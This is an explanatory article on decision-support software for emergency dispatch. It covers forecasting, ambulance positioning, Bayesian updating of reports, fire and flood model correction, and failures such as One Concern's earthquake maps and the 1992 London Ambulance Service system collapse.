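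Experts could reduce these problems by reviewing cases before the centre stores them. They could also store the lesson from a case instead of the decision. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) proposes something similar for language models, which would draw general knowledge from past cases instead of copying past answers. After flood A, an expert might record that one boat was too few for the people trapped. This would be more useful than recording only the deployment, but it comes close to writing a rule, which would need to be maintained.

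### Simulated cases for nuclear accidents

Reviewing past cases doesn't help when there are hardly any, and nuclear accidents are an extreme example. *Knowledge database and case-based reasoning* (Raskob, Möhrle and Bai, 2016) describes a European case base for nuclear emergencies with 130 cases, of which only 16 are historic. Those 16 come from four events: the Windscale fire, Chernobyl, Fukushima and the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko, which was not a reactor accident.

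The other cases are fictitious. Ten cases for the period before a release apply a European scheme for urgent protection. Under this scheme, authorities prepare to evacuate people within 5 kilometres of a plant, and to have people within 20 kilometres shelter and take iodine tablets. They also plan how to extend evacuation to 20 kilometres, and sheltering and iodine to 100. These ten cases are written rules stored as incidents. Another 96 come from JRODOS, a computer simulation of radioactive releases, and cover different combinations of severity, season, weather and population. Eight more deal with the long-term clean-up.

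Unlike the case base for medical calls, which is used to pick a vehicle within seconds, this one shows decision makers similar events, the strategies used in them and the consequences, so that they can choose protective measures for a whole region. The attributes that matter may change as an accident develops, so European experts voted on their importance separately for each phase.

Simulated cases have an advantage over ordinary dispatch records because they include results. For each simulated release, the case base gives the size of the area to evacuate or shelter, the number of people affected and the cost. But these results are only as accurate as the simulation. Raskob and colleagues analysed the scenarios and found that severity on the international accident scale mattered most for early measures, followed by the weather, while season hardly mattered. Real accidents may not follow this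 pattern, and officials may have to act before they know how severe the accident will be.

Simulated cases are useful in training too. *Using Case-Based Reasoning to Overcome High Computing Cost Interactive Simulations* (Vázquez-Salceda, Sànchez-Marrè and Cortés) describes a system for teaching emergency management. Some of its simulations take several minutes to compute, so the teachers run them in advance and store them as cases. A trainee who changes the wind speed, for example, gets the closest stored result without waiting. In one exercise, a train catches fire in the 6.3-kilometre Grauholz tunnel in Switzerland, and the stored results show how heat and smoke spread.

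The system can also adapt stored results to new conditions, for example by calculating a value between two of them. This works if the results change gradually, but they can change abruptly, as when a tanker in a burning tunnel ruptures. A fire halfway between two stored fires may therefore have a very different result from either. Training managers gave the system a good preliminary assessment, but Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues had not yet measured its accuracy or tried it in a live emergency.

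### Decisions that need more than a precedent

Some decisions would remain difficult even with a large case base. Systems that learn from similar past events may help officials find evacuation routes and allocate buses, but they are much less likely to help them decide whether to evacuate. That decision depends on the particular circumstances and on how officials weigh competing aims. Many emergencies also arise from combinations of events that nobody anticipated, and officials then need knowledge that experienced people have never written down.

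At the care home, records of past floods could help the incident commander estimate how long it takes to move 30 residents by boat, but they could not determine whether to move frail people through cold water in the dark or take them upstairs and hope the river stops rising. Any boat used there also can't be used to help the people in the car.

Raskob and colleagues accept that the small number of historic events limits their method, so they add scenarios that experts have confirmed to the case base. *Case-Based Decision Support for Disaster Management* (2020), Möhrle's later doctoral thesis on nuclear accidents, also accounts for uncertainty and combines past experience with expert knowledge. The same approach could help with the flood. At 20 centimetres an hour, the river would rise another 60 centimetres in three hours. A simulation could show whether the upper floor would stay dry and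 whether boats could still reach the building. An engineer could then correct the stored plan if a wall had collapsed since it was written.

Simulations and expert revisions answer the complaint about missing precedents better than the one about judgement. Simulations can include floods that have never happened, but only if someone thought of them beforehand. Experts who revise a stored plan still have to weigh the danger to the residents against the danger to the people in the car, and a similarity score can't do that for them. If the software finds one flood in which crews evacuated a care home and another in which they moved the residents upstairs, it should show the commander both, because the two plans can't be sensibly averaged.

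## How models trained on incident records forecast demand and place units

A model trained on incident records uses thousands of past incidents to estimate how many calls each district will produce in the next few hours, whereas case-based software uses only the few that most resemble a new incident. A coordinator can use the estimate to decide where units, including any spare ambulance, should wait before calls come in.

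*Designing Decision Support Systems for Emergency Response*, by Pettet, Baxter and colleagues, describes a pipeline for everyday road accidents in Tennessee. It uses data on past accidents, roads, traffic and weather to forecast where and when accidents will happen, then positions units to meet them and recommends which unit to send. Another component searches drivers' reports on the navigation app Waze for accidents that nobody has phoned in yet. On past data from Nashville, this component detected more than 40% of accidents earlier than the usual channels did.

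### Forecasting road accidents

In *Learning Incident Prediction Models Over Large Geographical Areas for Emergency Response Systems*, Vazirizade, El Said and colleagues (2021) built a forecasting model from records of about 78,000 accidents on Tennessee's interstate highways between 2017 and 2020. They added traffic speeds at five-minute intervals, hourly readings from 40 weather stations, and each road's shape and number of lanes. They divided the highways into about 5,000 segments and the day into six four-hour windows, because responders said they usually reposition units every four hours.

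More than 99% of the combinations of road segment and time window contain no accident, so a model has few accidents to learn from. Vazirizade and colleagues first dropped the segments with almost no accidents. They split the rest into two groups by accident frequency, then rebalanced the training data by repeating windows with an accident or discarding windows without one. They then trained several kinds of model, including neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

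The model that Tennessee's responders already used draws its forecasts from the frequency of past accidents in similar conditions. Of the windows in which it forecast an accident, 3.8% had one, and it caught 4.2% of the windows with accidents. For the best random forest, these figures were 20.6% and 30.4%, a large improvement, though about four in five of its accident forecasts were still wrong. The old model was right about 95.5% of all windows and the new one about 95.4%, but this measure is of little use here because a model that never forecast an accident would have scored about 98%.

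Responders said it would help them most to know which road segments were riskier than others. The old model did quite well at this, with a correlation of 0.82 between its forecasts and the actual spread of accidents across the road network, higher than any of the new models. When Vazirizade and colleagues compared only the ranking of the segments, the best new model scored 0.65 and the old one 0.61. The new models seem to have improved forecasts of when accidents happen more than forecasts of where.

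### Turning the forecast into positions

The next step is to choose where the units wait, usually by minimizing the average distance from an expected accident to the nearest unit. The software adds units one at a time, picking the spot that lowers the average most. This is fast but can miss the best overall arrangement.

It also ignores that a unit attending one accident can't attend the next. Vazirizade and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any unit that would cover a large share of the expected accidents, so the software places several units close together near busy roads. They tested the result in a simulator that replayed real accidents and sent the nearest free unit to each.

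With ten units, the old forecast and no penalty, an average of 0.54 accidents per four-hour window happened while every unit was busy. Adding the penalty reduced this to 0.46, and using the best random forest as well reduced it to 0.38. With 15 units, the average was only 0.02 with the old forecast and no penalty. Five more units therefore helped far more than a better model, although few agencies can simply buy them. These figures all come from the simulator, so they are not evidence of the shorter response times "in the field" promised in the abstract.

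A model's forecasting score was a poor guide to its usefulness. The model with the lowest average, 0.37, forecast accidents noticeably worse than the best random forest. Pettet and colleagues saw the same pattern in response times and concluded that developers should test a forecast together with the deployments it leads to.

### A place for the spare ambulance

Suppose that on an ordinary evening, the county from the flood example has to station its spare ambulance in one of two districts, North or South. The forecast gives the calls to expect, and a map gives the minutes the ambulance would save on each. Multiplying the two gives the gain:

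| | Calls an hour | Minutes saved on each | Minutes saved an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| South | 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 |
| South, during a phone outage | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 |

South gets the ambulance even though it has half as many calls, because its callers would otherwise wait much longer. A map of past incidents could easily have led planners to choose the busier area instead. Tennessee's engineers work from such maps and typically place responders where the most accidents have happened.

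Suppose a phone outage cuts South's recorded rate to 0.1 calls an hour. South's gain falls to 0.8 and the software moves the ambulance to North, although just as many people in South need help. The software makes this switch whenever South's recorded rate drops below 0.15, so an outage that blocks slightly more than half of South's calls is enough to cause it.

Pettet, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Planning for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Smart and Connected Communities*, use similar reasoning to distribute ambulances among the regions of Nashville. Their software gives each region enough ambulances to keep up with its calls, starting with the busiest. It then assigns any remaining ambulance to the region where it would reduce waiting most. They assume that the city has enough ambulances for every region, and warn that the method may otherwise leave some regions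 with none. In a disaster, the quietest regions would be the last to receive ambulances.

### Why the nearest ambulance can be the wrong one

Every dispatch changes how well the remaining ambulances cover the area, so a planner has to consider positioning and dispatch together. The Nashville researchers describe the problem as a sequence of states, actions and costs. A state lists the waiting calls and each ambulance's position, destination and availability. An action sends an ambulance to a call or to a station to wait. The cost of a dispatch is the response time. Moving an ambulance to a station has no cost of its own, but it affects the response times of later calls.

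The planner looks for the actions with the lowest expected total:

total cost = sum over calls of (discount factor^time until the dispatch × response time)

The discount factor gives less weight to response times further in the future. If it is 0.9 per hour, a 10-minute response two hours from now counts as 8.1 minutes.

Sending the nearest ambulance does not always minimize total expected response time. Suppose Ambulance A is 4 minutes from a caller and Ambulance B is 7 minutes away. There is a 50% chance that somebody else in A's district will call before the first ambulance sent is free again. A could reach that second caller in 4 minutes, but B would need 16. If B's district stays quiet and later response times are not discounted, the expected total is 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12 minutes for sending A first and 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 9 minutes for sending B first. Sending B first is better whenever the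 chance of a second call is above 25%.

This treats a minute as equally important on every call. The extra three minutes hardly matter for a sprained ankle, but they could kill someone in cardiac arrest. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (Lin, Long and Nguyen, 2026) uses a survival model in which about 49% of patients survive with immediate resuscitation and about 22% after a four-minute delay. Pettet and colleagues report that because the dispatcher may not know which kind of call it is, legal constraints oblige agencies to send the nearest free unit. Their pipeline follows that rule for every dispatch and optimises only where the units wait. Lin and colleagues cite studies in which policies that plan dispatches and positions together did better than always sending the closest free ambulance.

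### Simulated futures and learned policies

A city with 20 ambulances and 30 stations, each with room for one ambulance, can arrange them in about 7 × 10^25 ways, far too many to check. Planners have two main ways to avoid checking them all.

One method, Monte Carlo tree search, tries out possible decisions in simulated futures. To place the spare ambulance, the software might draw a possible evening from the forecast, with one call from South at 19:10 and two from North soon after. It puts the ambulance in South, sends the nearest free unit to each simulated call and adds up the response times. It does the same with the ambulance in North, then repeats both on other simulated evenings. As results come in, it runs more simulations of the placements that look promising and the decisions that could follow them. When time runs out, it recommends the placement with the lowest average total response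 time.

The forecast and the number of simulated futures both limit what the search can find. *On Algorithmic Decision Procedures in Emergency Response Systems* (2020) averages the results of each ambulance's options over five simulated chains of incidents. If a multiple crash happens on one evening in a hundred, five simulated evenings will include none about 95% of the time.

The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the software learns by trial and error before it goes into service. In a simulator, it takes an action, records the penalty and moves to the next state. It then updates its estimate of that action's long-run penalty, using the penalty it just recorded plus its current estimate for what follows. It occasionally takes a random action, in case one is better than the action it currently rates best. After many rounds it has a policy, which assigns an action to every state,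 so a dispatcher can get a recommendation almost at once.

When the city changes, for example because a station closes, the developers may have to retrain a policy, whereas tree search can use the new list of stations for its next decision. But tree search on a whole city takes too long, so the Nashville researchers divided the city into regions and searched each one separately. With five regions, each with four ambulances and six stations, there are only 360 arrangements per region, or 1,800 in all. In another version, each ambulance's software plans for that ambulance alone. This still works when the radio network is patchy, but the software has to predict what the other ambulances will do.

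In simulations of Nashville, average response times were shorter when each ambulance computed its own plan than when a single central planner directed them all, and shorter still when planning was divided by region. The overview by Pettet and colleagues gives no figures for these gains. The 2020 test of ambulance-level planning used 2,728 accidents from January 2019 and a model trained on 35,858 accidents from the year before. It assumed that every incident kept an ambulance busy for the same length of time, which wouldn't hold in a flood.

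### ASTER and work from 2026

The Tennessee pipeline trains its forecasting model first and then plans with the result. *ASTER* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) trains forecasting and planning together, so that the model learns which forecasts lead to useful deployments. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the system gains points for sending a unit to an area where an incident then happens and for sending it early, and loses points for false alarms and long journeys. A city can change the weight of each of these four factors.

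ASTER also plans further ahead when more units are free. For example, with a maximum of 12 half-hour steps and half the units available, it plans three hours ahead. This choice is debatable because coordinators have the most reason to plan ahead when units are scarce. Even so, in one example from New York police data, ASTER held some units back while a competing method used all of them at once.

Chen and colleagues compared ASTER with nine forecasting methods on New York traffic accidents, crimes and ambulance calls, and on traffic incidents around Orange, California. They used real incidents but simulated the units. The main measure was the success rate, the share of incidents in areas where the software had already sent a unit. They report an average gain of 11.15% over the second-best method. On the ambulance calls, ASTER's success rate was 28%, compared with 25% for the best competitor.

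On the California data, ASTER's success rate was 30%, while two of the older methods reached 31% and 34%. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that ASTER consistently beat every competitor. The competitors were also at a disadvantage because they were forecasting methods, to which the team had added a simple rule that served the areas with the highest forecasts first. A comparison with a planner designed for ambulances would better show ASTER's value to a dispatch centre.

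Research from 2026 focuses more on uncertain travel times. Lin and colleagues worked with the Hong Kong Fire Services Department to study when to send a second ambulance to a cardiac arrest. In one simulated trip, Google's forecast was 712 seconds from one depot and 802 from the other. Traffic then worsened for the first ambulance, which took 932 seconds, while the second took 792. Sending two ambulances to every cardiac arrest would guard against such delays, but it would leave fewer ambulances for other patients.

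One dispatch program decides whether to recommend a second ambulance by considering a range of plausible traffic conditions. For each, it compares the travel time on the first ambulance's route with the time on the fastest route from either of two depots. The largest difference is the most time a second ambulance could plausibly save. If it exceeds a threshold, which accounts for having one fewer ambulance available, the program recommends sending the second ambulance.

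Whether a second ambulance from another depot seems worth sending depends on which traffic conditions count as plausible. For the same trip, Google's estimates ranged from 668 to 1,379 seconds from the first depot and from 646 to 1,233 seconds from the second. A traffic jam tends to slow both routes, so pairing the slowest estimate for one depot with the fastest for the other can exaggerate the benefit. Here that pairing gives a saving of 733 seconds, and similar calculations would justify a second ambulance on almost any call. Lin and colleagues' model avoids this by making roads with similar characteristics slow down together. With about the same number of ambulances sent, it gave shorter travel times than fixed districts or Google's forecasts, but this has been shown only in replays of past cardiac arrests and in simulation.

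*Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026) also uses simulation to compare policies by their average cost, and it scores how well prepared a fleet is for future calls. All of these tests concern routine emergencies, and none measured response times in a centre that was using the software.

### When the records no longer fit

Distribution shift affects both the forecast and the simulator that tests it. Regular retraining can keep up with slow shifts, such as the extra traffic from a new housing estate. Vazirizade and colleagues added a month of data at a time. But a flood can arrive and peak within one four-hour window, too fast for retraining to keep up. The model may have learned from ordinary storms that rain brings more accidents, but a road under two metres of water has no traffic and therefore no accidents, and the people beside it need rescue by boat.

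*A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models* (2020) notes that many studies assume the environment doesn't change, and advises agencies to evaluate models and simulators carefully before using them. Pettet and colleagues report that both of their Nashville planners adapted to large shifts in where incidents happened and to ambulance failures. In a real emergency, someone would first have to notice the shift and correct the forecast. One of ASTER's data sets covers New York from January to August 2020, when the pandemic changed how people travelled. Chen and colleagues report averages over the test weeks, which hide any effect of that change.

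Incident records can also be misleading when nothing has changed. They omit people who can't get through to the centre, can't make themselves understood or are afraid to contact the authorities. If such people are concentrated in one district, its recorded rate will always be too low. Driver reports from Waze could widen the gap between districts, because they are likely to be scarce where few people use the app.

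Cleaning the data can remove more incidents. Vazirizade and colleagues removed 23% of the accidents from their data when they dropped road segments with few accidents. This was sensible for training, but drivers who crash on those segments need ambulances just as much as other drivers do.

A coordinator who knows what share of calls is missing can correct the rate. If an outage has cut off two-thirds of the phones in South, dividing the recorded 0.1 calls an hour by the one-third of phones still working gives 0.3, and South gets the ambulance back. The correction assumes that people with and without working phones need help equally often. Correcting for people who never call is harder, because nobody knows how many there are. Hospital admissions could give some idea, since they include patients who arrived without an ambulance.

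Deployments also shape later records. Suppose the ambulance stays in North after the phones are working again. People in South now wait eight minutes longer, and some start driving their relatives to hospital instead of calling. If more than half do so, South's recorded rate stays below 0.15. The software keeps the ambulance in North, and each month of new records seems to confirm the choice. Most people with a serious emergency will probably still call, so this effect may be weak for cardiac arrests. It is likely to be stronger for crime, since police record some offences only because they are there to see them. Pettet and colleagues say their approach does not extend to crime, which has different dynamics, whereas ASTER was tested on crime.

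Testing a model on the same records won't reveal these problems, because if people in South never called, the simulation won't include any ambulances arriving late for them. Pettet and colleagues warn that a model can hardly learn to be fair from unfair past data without outside intervention, and they leave the question to future work.

### One Concern's earthquake forecasts

Cities have even less data to learn from when they prepare for earthquakes. One Concern, a Silicon Valley company, sold software that forecast damage to buildings so that officials could decide where to send crews first. The company claimed the forecasts were up to 85% accurate within 15 minutes of an earthquake. In a report by NPR (2018), a fire chief whose station is beside the San Andreas fault said he was "very confident" in the software, although he had not yet used it in a real earthquake.

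In August 2019 the *New York Times* reported that some cities had found serious errors. Risk & Insurance's *Carriers Will Pay When Insurtech Doesn’t Deliver on Big Promises* (2019), summarising the report, says an official in Seattle noticed that the analysis left out a big-box store and parts of a university campus because the company had no data on them. In a slightly different account, Mind Matters (2020), a commentary site, says the software relied mainly on residential data and missed a Costco warehouse, and that the University of Washington disappeared when the company added the warehouse. In either case, an incident commander looking at the map could have mistaken missing data for an undamaged building.

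A few cities did not renew their contracts. Critics complained that One Concern had not explained how it tested its accuracy or submitted its results to independent review, and that much of its data was available for free. They also objected that insurers were paying for the software in Seattle and Kumamoto, Japan, in exchange for data and models.

The company replied that it kept its methods secret for competitive reasons and had never claimed that the software should replace responders' judgement. It said the software would always have a margin of error and was valuable because it brought scattered data together. It defended the insurers' role as a way to help cities pay.

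A year later, One Concern (2020) published a letter from reviewers who had examined its earthquake model, mainly at a meeting with the company's staff. They found that the model's results generally agreed well with the damage observed in the 1994 Northridge and 2016 Kumamoto earthquakes, and with a simulated earthquake from a US government study. They attributed systematic differences to the lists of buildings and to factors such as local ground motion. They urged the company to improve its building data and publish in scholarly journals.

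The letter answers some of the criticism but gives no accuracy figure or test of whether a forecast made within 15 minutes would send crews to the right streets. Despite the criticism, Carrier Management (2021) reported that the Japanese insurer SOMPO was investing another $45 million, and One Concern announced plans to extend their joint project to at least six Japanese cities and to private companies. In the description accompanying the letter, One Concern offers to help organisations analyse and price the risk of disruption but does not mention directing emergency crews.

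## How recommendations are revised as reports arrive

The software starts with an estimate from a forecast made before the incident, and the first reports may contradict it. The software may then have to change a probability, withdraw a conclusion that is no longer supported, or recommend new orders for crews already on the move. In the flooded county, one alarm could lead to all three changes.

### An alarm on the levee

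At 02:20 a sensor reports a breach in the levee that protects a village downstream. Before the alarm, the county's engineers put the chance of a breach that night at 10%. The sensor detects 80% of breaches and gives a false alarm on 5% of similar nights when the levee holds.

In 1,000 such nights, the levee would break on 100, and the sensor would detect 80 of the breaches. On the other 900 nights, it would give 45 false alarms. So 80 of the 125 alarms would be real, which means an alarm raises the probability of a breach from 10% to 64%. If the engineers had initially put the probability at 1%, the same alarm would have raised it to only 14%.

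Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that suits a stream of reports. It works with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report is if there is a breach than if there is none. For the alarm it is 80% ÷ 5%, or 16. The odds of a breach were 1 to 9 before the alarm, and multiplying them by 16 gives 16 to 9, which is again a probability of 64%.

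At 02:30 a camera shows an intact levee. That view is nine times more likely if there is no breach, so the software divides the odds of a breach by nine. The odds fall to 16 to 81, a probability of 16%. This is still above the original 10%, because a camera can miss a breach in the dark.

Engineers can rarely measure these ratios well. Few levees break, so the 80% probably comes from tests. The 5% false alarm rate also has to be for the right period. If the sensor took a reading every minute and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would give about three false alarms an hour.

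### Counting one alarm twice

Suppose a river engineer sees the alarm on her own screen before the camera view arrives and phones to say the levee has broken. The dispatcher enters her call as a second report. If the software treats the call as independent of the alarm, it multiplies the odds by 16 again and the probability rises to 97%. The camera view then lowers it only to 76%, when the correct figure is 16%. If the county keeps a boat at the village whenever the probability exceeds 50%, the boat stays there while people wait on a roof elsewhere.

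The engineer would have phoned whether the alarm was true or false, so her call has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the probability. A second sensor deserves more weight than her call but perhaps much less than the first alarm, because the same heavy rain could set off both. Suppose the second sensor goes off after 90% of true alarms and 60% of false ones. Its likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises the probability from 64% to 73%.

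Software can avoid double counting if it stores the origin of each report and gives a retelling the same origin as the report it repeats. But people seldom mention where they heard something, so a dispatcher can ask "Did you see it yourself?", which takes a few seconds.

### Withdrawing a conclusion

If a technician then finds that the sensor had a damaged cable and would have sounded in any case, the alarm is no longer evidence of anything. The software should remove the alarm's factor of 16 and keep the camera view, which leaves odds of 1 to 81, or about 1%. It can do this only if it has stored every report with its ratio, because it can't calculate the alarm's contribution from the latest estimate of 16% alone.

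Software that uses written rules also has to track which conclusions depend on which reports, because forward chaining only adds facts. If the wind turns out to be 50 km/h rather than the reported 85 km/h, the software has to withdraw the ban on helicopters and the second boat it recommended because of that ban, and recommend the helicopter again.

An expert system can revise its recommendations through a method called truth maintenance, which stores each conclusion with the facts and rules that produced it. When someone withdraws a fact, the software removes any conclusion that depended on it and has no other support. It repeats this check for conclusions that depended on the removed ones, then runs the rules again. For example, if the report that led the system to recommend a second boat is withdrawn, the system still recommends that boat if another caller has reported ten people on the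 roof and a different rule sends two boats for that many.

Two conclusions can also support each other after the original evidence for them has been withdrawn. Suppose the low bridge and the east road lie at the same height, so the county has written one rule that infers a flooded road from a flooded bridge and another that infers the reverse. If the bridge was closed because of a gauge reading that turns out to be false, the software can still infer each flood from the other. It should therefore keep only conclusions that it can trace back to an observation that has not been withdrawn.

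### Correcting fire and flood models

Much of what software concludes about a flood or wildfire comes from a simulation of how the hazard will spread. Engineers correct these simulations by data assimilation. The model forecasts the water level, a gauge measures it, and the software moves the forecast towards the measurement before running the model onwards. How far it moves depends on the likely error of each:

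corrected level = forecast + weight × (measurement − forecast)

weight = forecast variance ÷ (forecast variance + measurement variance)

The variance here is the square of the typical error. Suppose the model forecasts a level of 3.0 metres with a typical error of 30 centimetres, and the gauge shows 3.4 metres with a typical error of 10 centimetres. The weight on the gauge reading is 900 ÷ (900 + 100), or 0.9, so the corrected level is 3.36 metres.

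The mill has no gauge, but the reading can still improve the forecast there. The software runs perhaps 30 versions of the model, each with slightly different rainfall or a slightly different riverbed. If versions with 10 extra centimetres of water at the gauge tend to have five extra at the mill, the software raises the mill's level by half the correction at the gauge, or 18 centimetres. This method is called the ensemble Kalman filter. *Towards Digital Twin in Flood Forecasting with Data Assimilation Satellite Earth Observations* (2025) notes that gauges are expensive, so a catchment has only a few. It cites a 2007 study in which the filter cut errors by up to 50%, but that study used synthetic measurements.

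For a wildfire, the software compares the forecast perimeter with the observed one. The fire model FARSITE calculates how points along the perimeter advance, so an error in one forecast carries over into the next. *Fire-EnSF* (2025) tested a new filter on four real fires, using half-day forecasts and 30 versions of the model. The new filter processed such fires within an hour, while the ensemble Kalman filter needed at least two days and had a high risk of failing. With one choice of settings, the new filter also lost one of the 30 model versions.

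A commander can use a result that takes an hour to compute, but usually not one that takes two days. But the test compared computing time on past fires, and a fast correction may still send crews to the wrong place. The test also included only fires whose perimeter formed a single closed shape. Strong wind can carry embers far ahead of a fire and start separate ones, as happened in Los Angeles.

### What commanders knew in the Los Angeles fires

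A fire model can be corrected with the fire's actual perimeter only if someone has observed it. In January 2025, the Eaton and Palisades fires killed 31 people and destroyed more than 16,000 structures in and around Los Angeles. The official reviews deal mainly with command and communications, but they also show what information would have been available to decision software.

According to Los Angeles County, wind grounded every aircraft at the Eaton fire by 6:45 p.m., about half an hour after they had started work. The fire spread east at first. From 10:50 p.m. callers reported fire west of Lake Avenue, in a part of Altadena with no evacuation order, but none of the locations they gave appears in the later record of damaged buildings. The first confirmed building fire there was at 12:55 a.m. At 2:18 a.m. firefighters radioed that the fire front appeared to be moving west. Commanders reassessed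 the area and at about 3:00 directed the county's emergency office to send evacuation messages, which went out at 3:25.

The decision took roughly 42 of those 67 minutes, and sending the messages took the other 25. A better fire forecast could have shortened only the decision, though it might also have led commanders to take the earlier calls more seriously. If each call is twice as likely when fire has reached the area as when it hasn't, five independent calls multiply the odds that it has by 32. But if all five callers saw the same glow over the same ridge, their calls may provide little more evidence than one.

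The Fire Safety Research Institute's *Southern California Fires Incident Analysis Report*, which California's governor requested, came out in October 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Botched Altadena evacuations, dysfunction in Pacific Palisades* (2026), the report describes how paramedics saw an ember storm in west Altadena, but their reports never reached the incident commanders. Sheriff's deputies were going door to door there more than three hours before the first evacuation alert. An earlier investigation, released by the County of Los Angeles Fire Department (2026), concluded that the commanders acted appropriately. Whether or not they did, software at the command post could not have used reports that never reached the commanders.

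Another message reached command, but its content is in dispute. Firefighters in Altadena remembered suggesting shortly before midnight that the foothills be evacuated as far as La Cañada, while command staff did not remember this. An amendment to McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) puts the call at 11:23 p.m. and adds two text messages sent at 11:30 and 11:32. The texts named only two zones, both already under evacuation orders. Sixteen months after the fire, investigators were still working out what the caller had recommended. If the recommendation had been entered in a shared log with the time and the zones, they would have known, and decision software could have read it that night.

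Outdated information also spread as if it were current. The phrase "The fire is moving east" had been true earlier in the evening, but Los Angeles County reports that it circulated on social media and made some residents west of Lake Avenue reluctant to leave. Software that gathers social media posts could count each repetition as new evidence unless it traces the repetitions to the first post.

Leaders in the Palisades and Eaton fires sometimes did not know where their firefighters were, according to CBS News' *New study on Palisades and Eaton fires identifies lessons for future*. The Los Angeles City Fire Department's *Palisades Fire After-Action Review Report* (2025) says that the department's operations centre repeatedly asked the command post which units it had and got conflicting answers. Mobile phone service failed for hours. Staff had to update one mapping system by hand to match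 another, and many members did not know the incident software because they rarely used it.

A program that proposes the nearest free unit would have been of little use with such a list. According to LAist, the county's first review also found that responders struggled to share information across unconnected platforms. Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* lists the review's suggested remedies, including dashboards that crews can use in the field and reliable satellite data. These would help only if crews had time to enter what they saw.

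### Marking doubtful reports

A dispatcher needs to know which reports behind a recommendation are weak, and the software needs the same information to revise its advice. Each report should therefore carry the time of the observation, the time of arrival, the place and the original source. Some reports need a further mark:

| Report | Mark | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Both times, shown together | Apply it to the moment of observation and recalculate from there |
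| Conflicting | "Disputed", with both versions | Show both and suggest a check that could settle the matter |
| Missing | "Unknown since", with the time of the last report | Widen the range of possible values |
| False | "Withdrawn", with the reason | Remove its effects but keep the entry |

The most common shortcut is to let each message replace the one that arrived before it. A crew might report at 02:05 that it is still at the station and at 02:15 that it has left. If the first report doesn't arrive until 02:25, after the second, the system will wrongly show the crew as still at the station.

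Missing reports are easy to overlook because nothing appears on the screen. On the county's west bank, where the radio mast has lost power, a boat's last known position may be 20 minutes old. At 20 km/h, the boat could be almost seven kilometres away by now. A circle of that radius around the old position is less tidy than a dot, but it shows where the boat could be. The map should also mark a district as unknown when its telephones are down.

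Dispatchers have little time to label reports, so the software can fill in the arrival time and often the place, and leave the dispatcher to record whether the caller saw the event.

### When new orders cost more than they save

In the county's flood, sending Boat 1 to the car at the ford and Boat 2 to the care home, instead of the reverse, saves 18 minutes if the dispatcher makes the swap before they leave. Suppose the software identifies this swap only after the boats have travelled for four minutes, and each must return to its starting point before taking the other route.

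If the boats carry on, Boat 1 has 6 of its 10 minutes left and Boat 2 has 26 of its 30, for a total of 32. If they swap, each needs 4 minutes to get back, then Boat 1 needs 8 to reach the car and Boat 2 needs 14 to reach the care home, for a total of 30. Swapping now saves only 2 minutes, down from 18, and even that is lost if each crew needs a minute to receive and confirm its new orders. Every minute of delay reduces the saving by four minutes, because each boat has one minute less of its present journey left and one minute more to travel back.

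The total leaves out how urgent each call is. After the swap, the people in the car would wait 12 more minutes instead of 26, while the care home would wait 18 instead of 6. If the car is about to go under, the dispatcher should swap the boats anyway. The calculation helps the dispatcher avoid the many smaller changes that only look worthwhile on the screen.

Repeated changes are worse. If a boat is halfway between two calls, five minutes from each, and travels two minutes towards one before being ordered to turn round, it is back at the halfway point two minutes later. Both groups have waited four minutes, and the boat is still five minutes from each. An estimate that fluctuates around a threshold could trigger such orders repeatedly.

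To prevent this, a planner can recommend a change only if it saves more than a fixed number of minutes. It can also use separate thresholds for sending a unit and recalling it. In the levee example, the county might send a boat to the village when the probability of a breach exceeds 60% and recall it only when the probability falls below 20%. The alarm at 64% would send the boat and the camera view at 16% would bring it back, but a drop from 61% to 55% would not change the plan. Wide margins make the plan slower to respond to real changes, so a dispatcher must be able to override them when there is an immediate threat to life.

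### The London Ambulance Service in October 1992

The London Ambulance Service received between 2,000 and 2,500 calls a day. Until 1992, its staff wrote the details of each call on a paper form, which a conveyor belt carried to the allocators who chose the ambulance. The allocators tracked vehicles using forms in a box and radio reports. The work was slow, and staff had to rely on memory to notice that two callers were describing the same accident.

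The London Ambulance Service wanted software to handle most dispatching. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes the plan. The software would propose the nearest available ambulance, and if it was within 11 minutes of the incident, the call taker could accept the proposal and send it. Allocators would handle the remaining incidents. Crews reported their progress by pressing buttons on a terminal in the vehicle, and a radio location system tracked their position. The inquiry team found little wrong with this design in principle, but it depended on almost perfect information.

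For the first nine months of 1992, the service used parts of the system alongside its paper records. For each of London's three divisions, an allocator, a radio operator and a dispatcher worked together to correct the vehicle records and override poor proposals. At 07:00 on Monday 26 October, managers switched to the full system. They removed the paper records, merged the three divisions into one, rearranged the control room and separated the allocators from the radio operators. Staff were to use only the software's proposals and keep voice contact with crews to a minimum.

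The records of where vehicles were and what they were doing soon became inaccurate. Some messages were lost in radio black spots, and others were held up when many crews logged on at the start of a shift. Crews under pressure forgot to press a button or pressed the buttons in the wrong order, and some crews took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. Staff could cope with these errors in the early morning, when there were few incidents. As the day got busier, the errors multiplied, and staff in the new room were much less able to spot them.

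The software then sent several ambulances to one incident, or sent one from far away when a nearer one was free. It had also lost track of some available vehicles, so it had fewer to offer. It put calls that an ambulance had already dealt with back on the waiting list if it had no record of the crew going through the expected stages of the job.

Each inconsistency also produced an exception message that staff had to resolve by hand, and unresolved messages produced more messages. As the lists grew, the software slowed down and the oldest entries scrolled off the top of the screen, where staff easily missed them. The software slowed further as free ambulances became scarce, because calculating journeys from more distant ones took longer. At one point staff cleared the whole queue to speed up the system. The inquiry team thought this had probably left more incidents without an ambulance.

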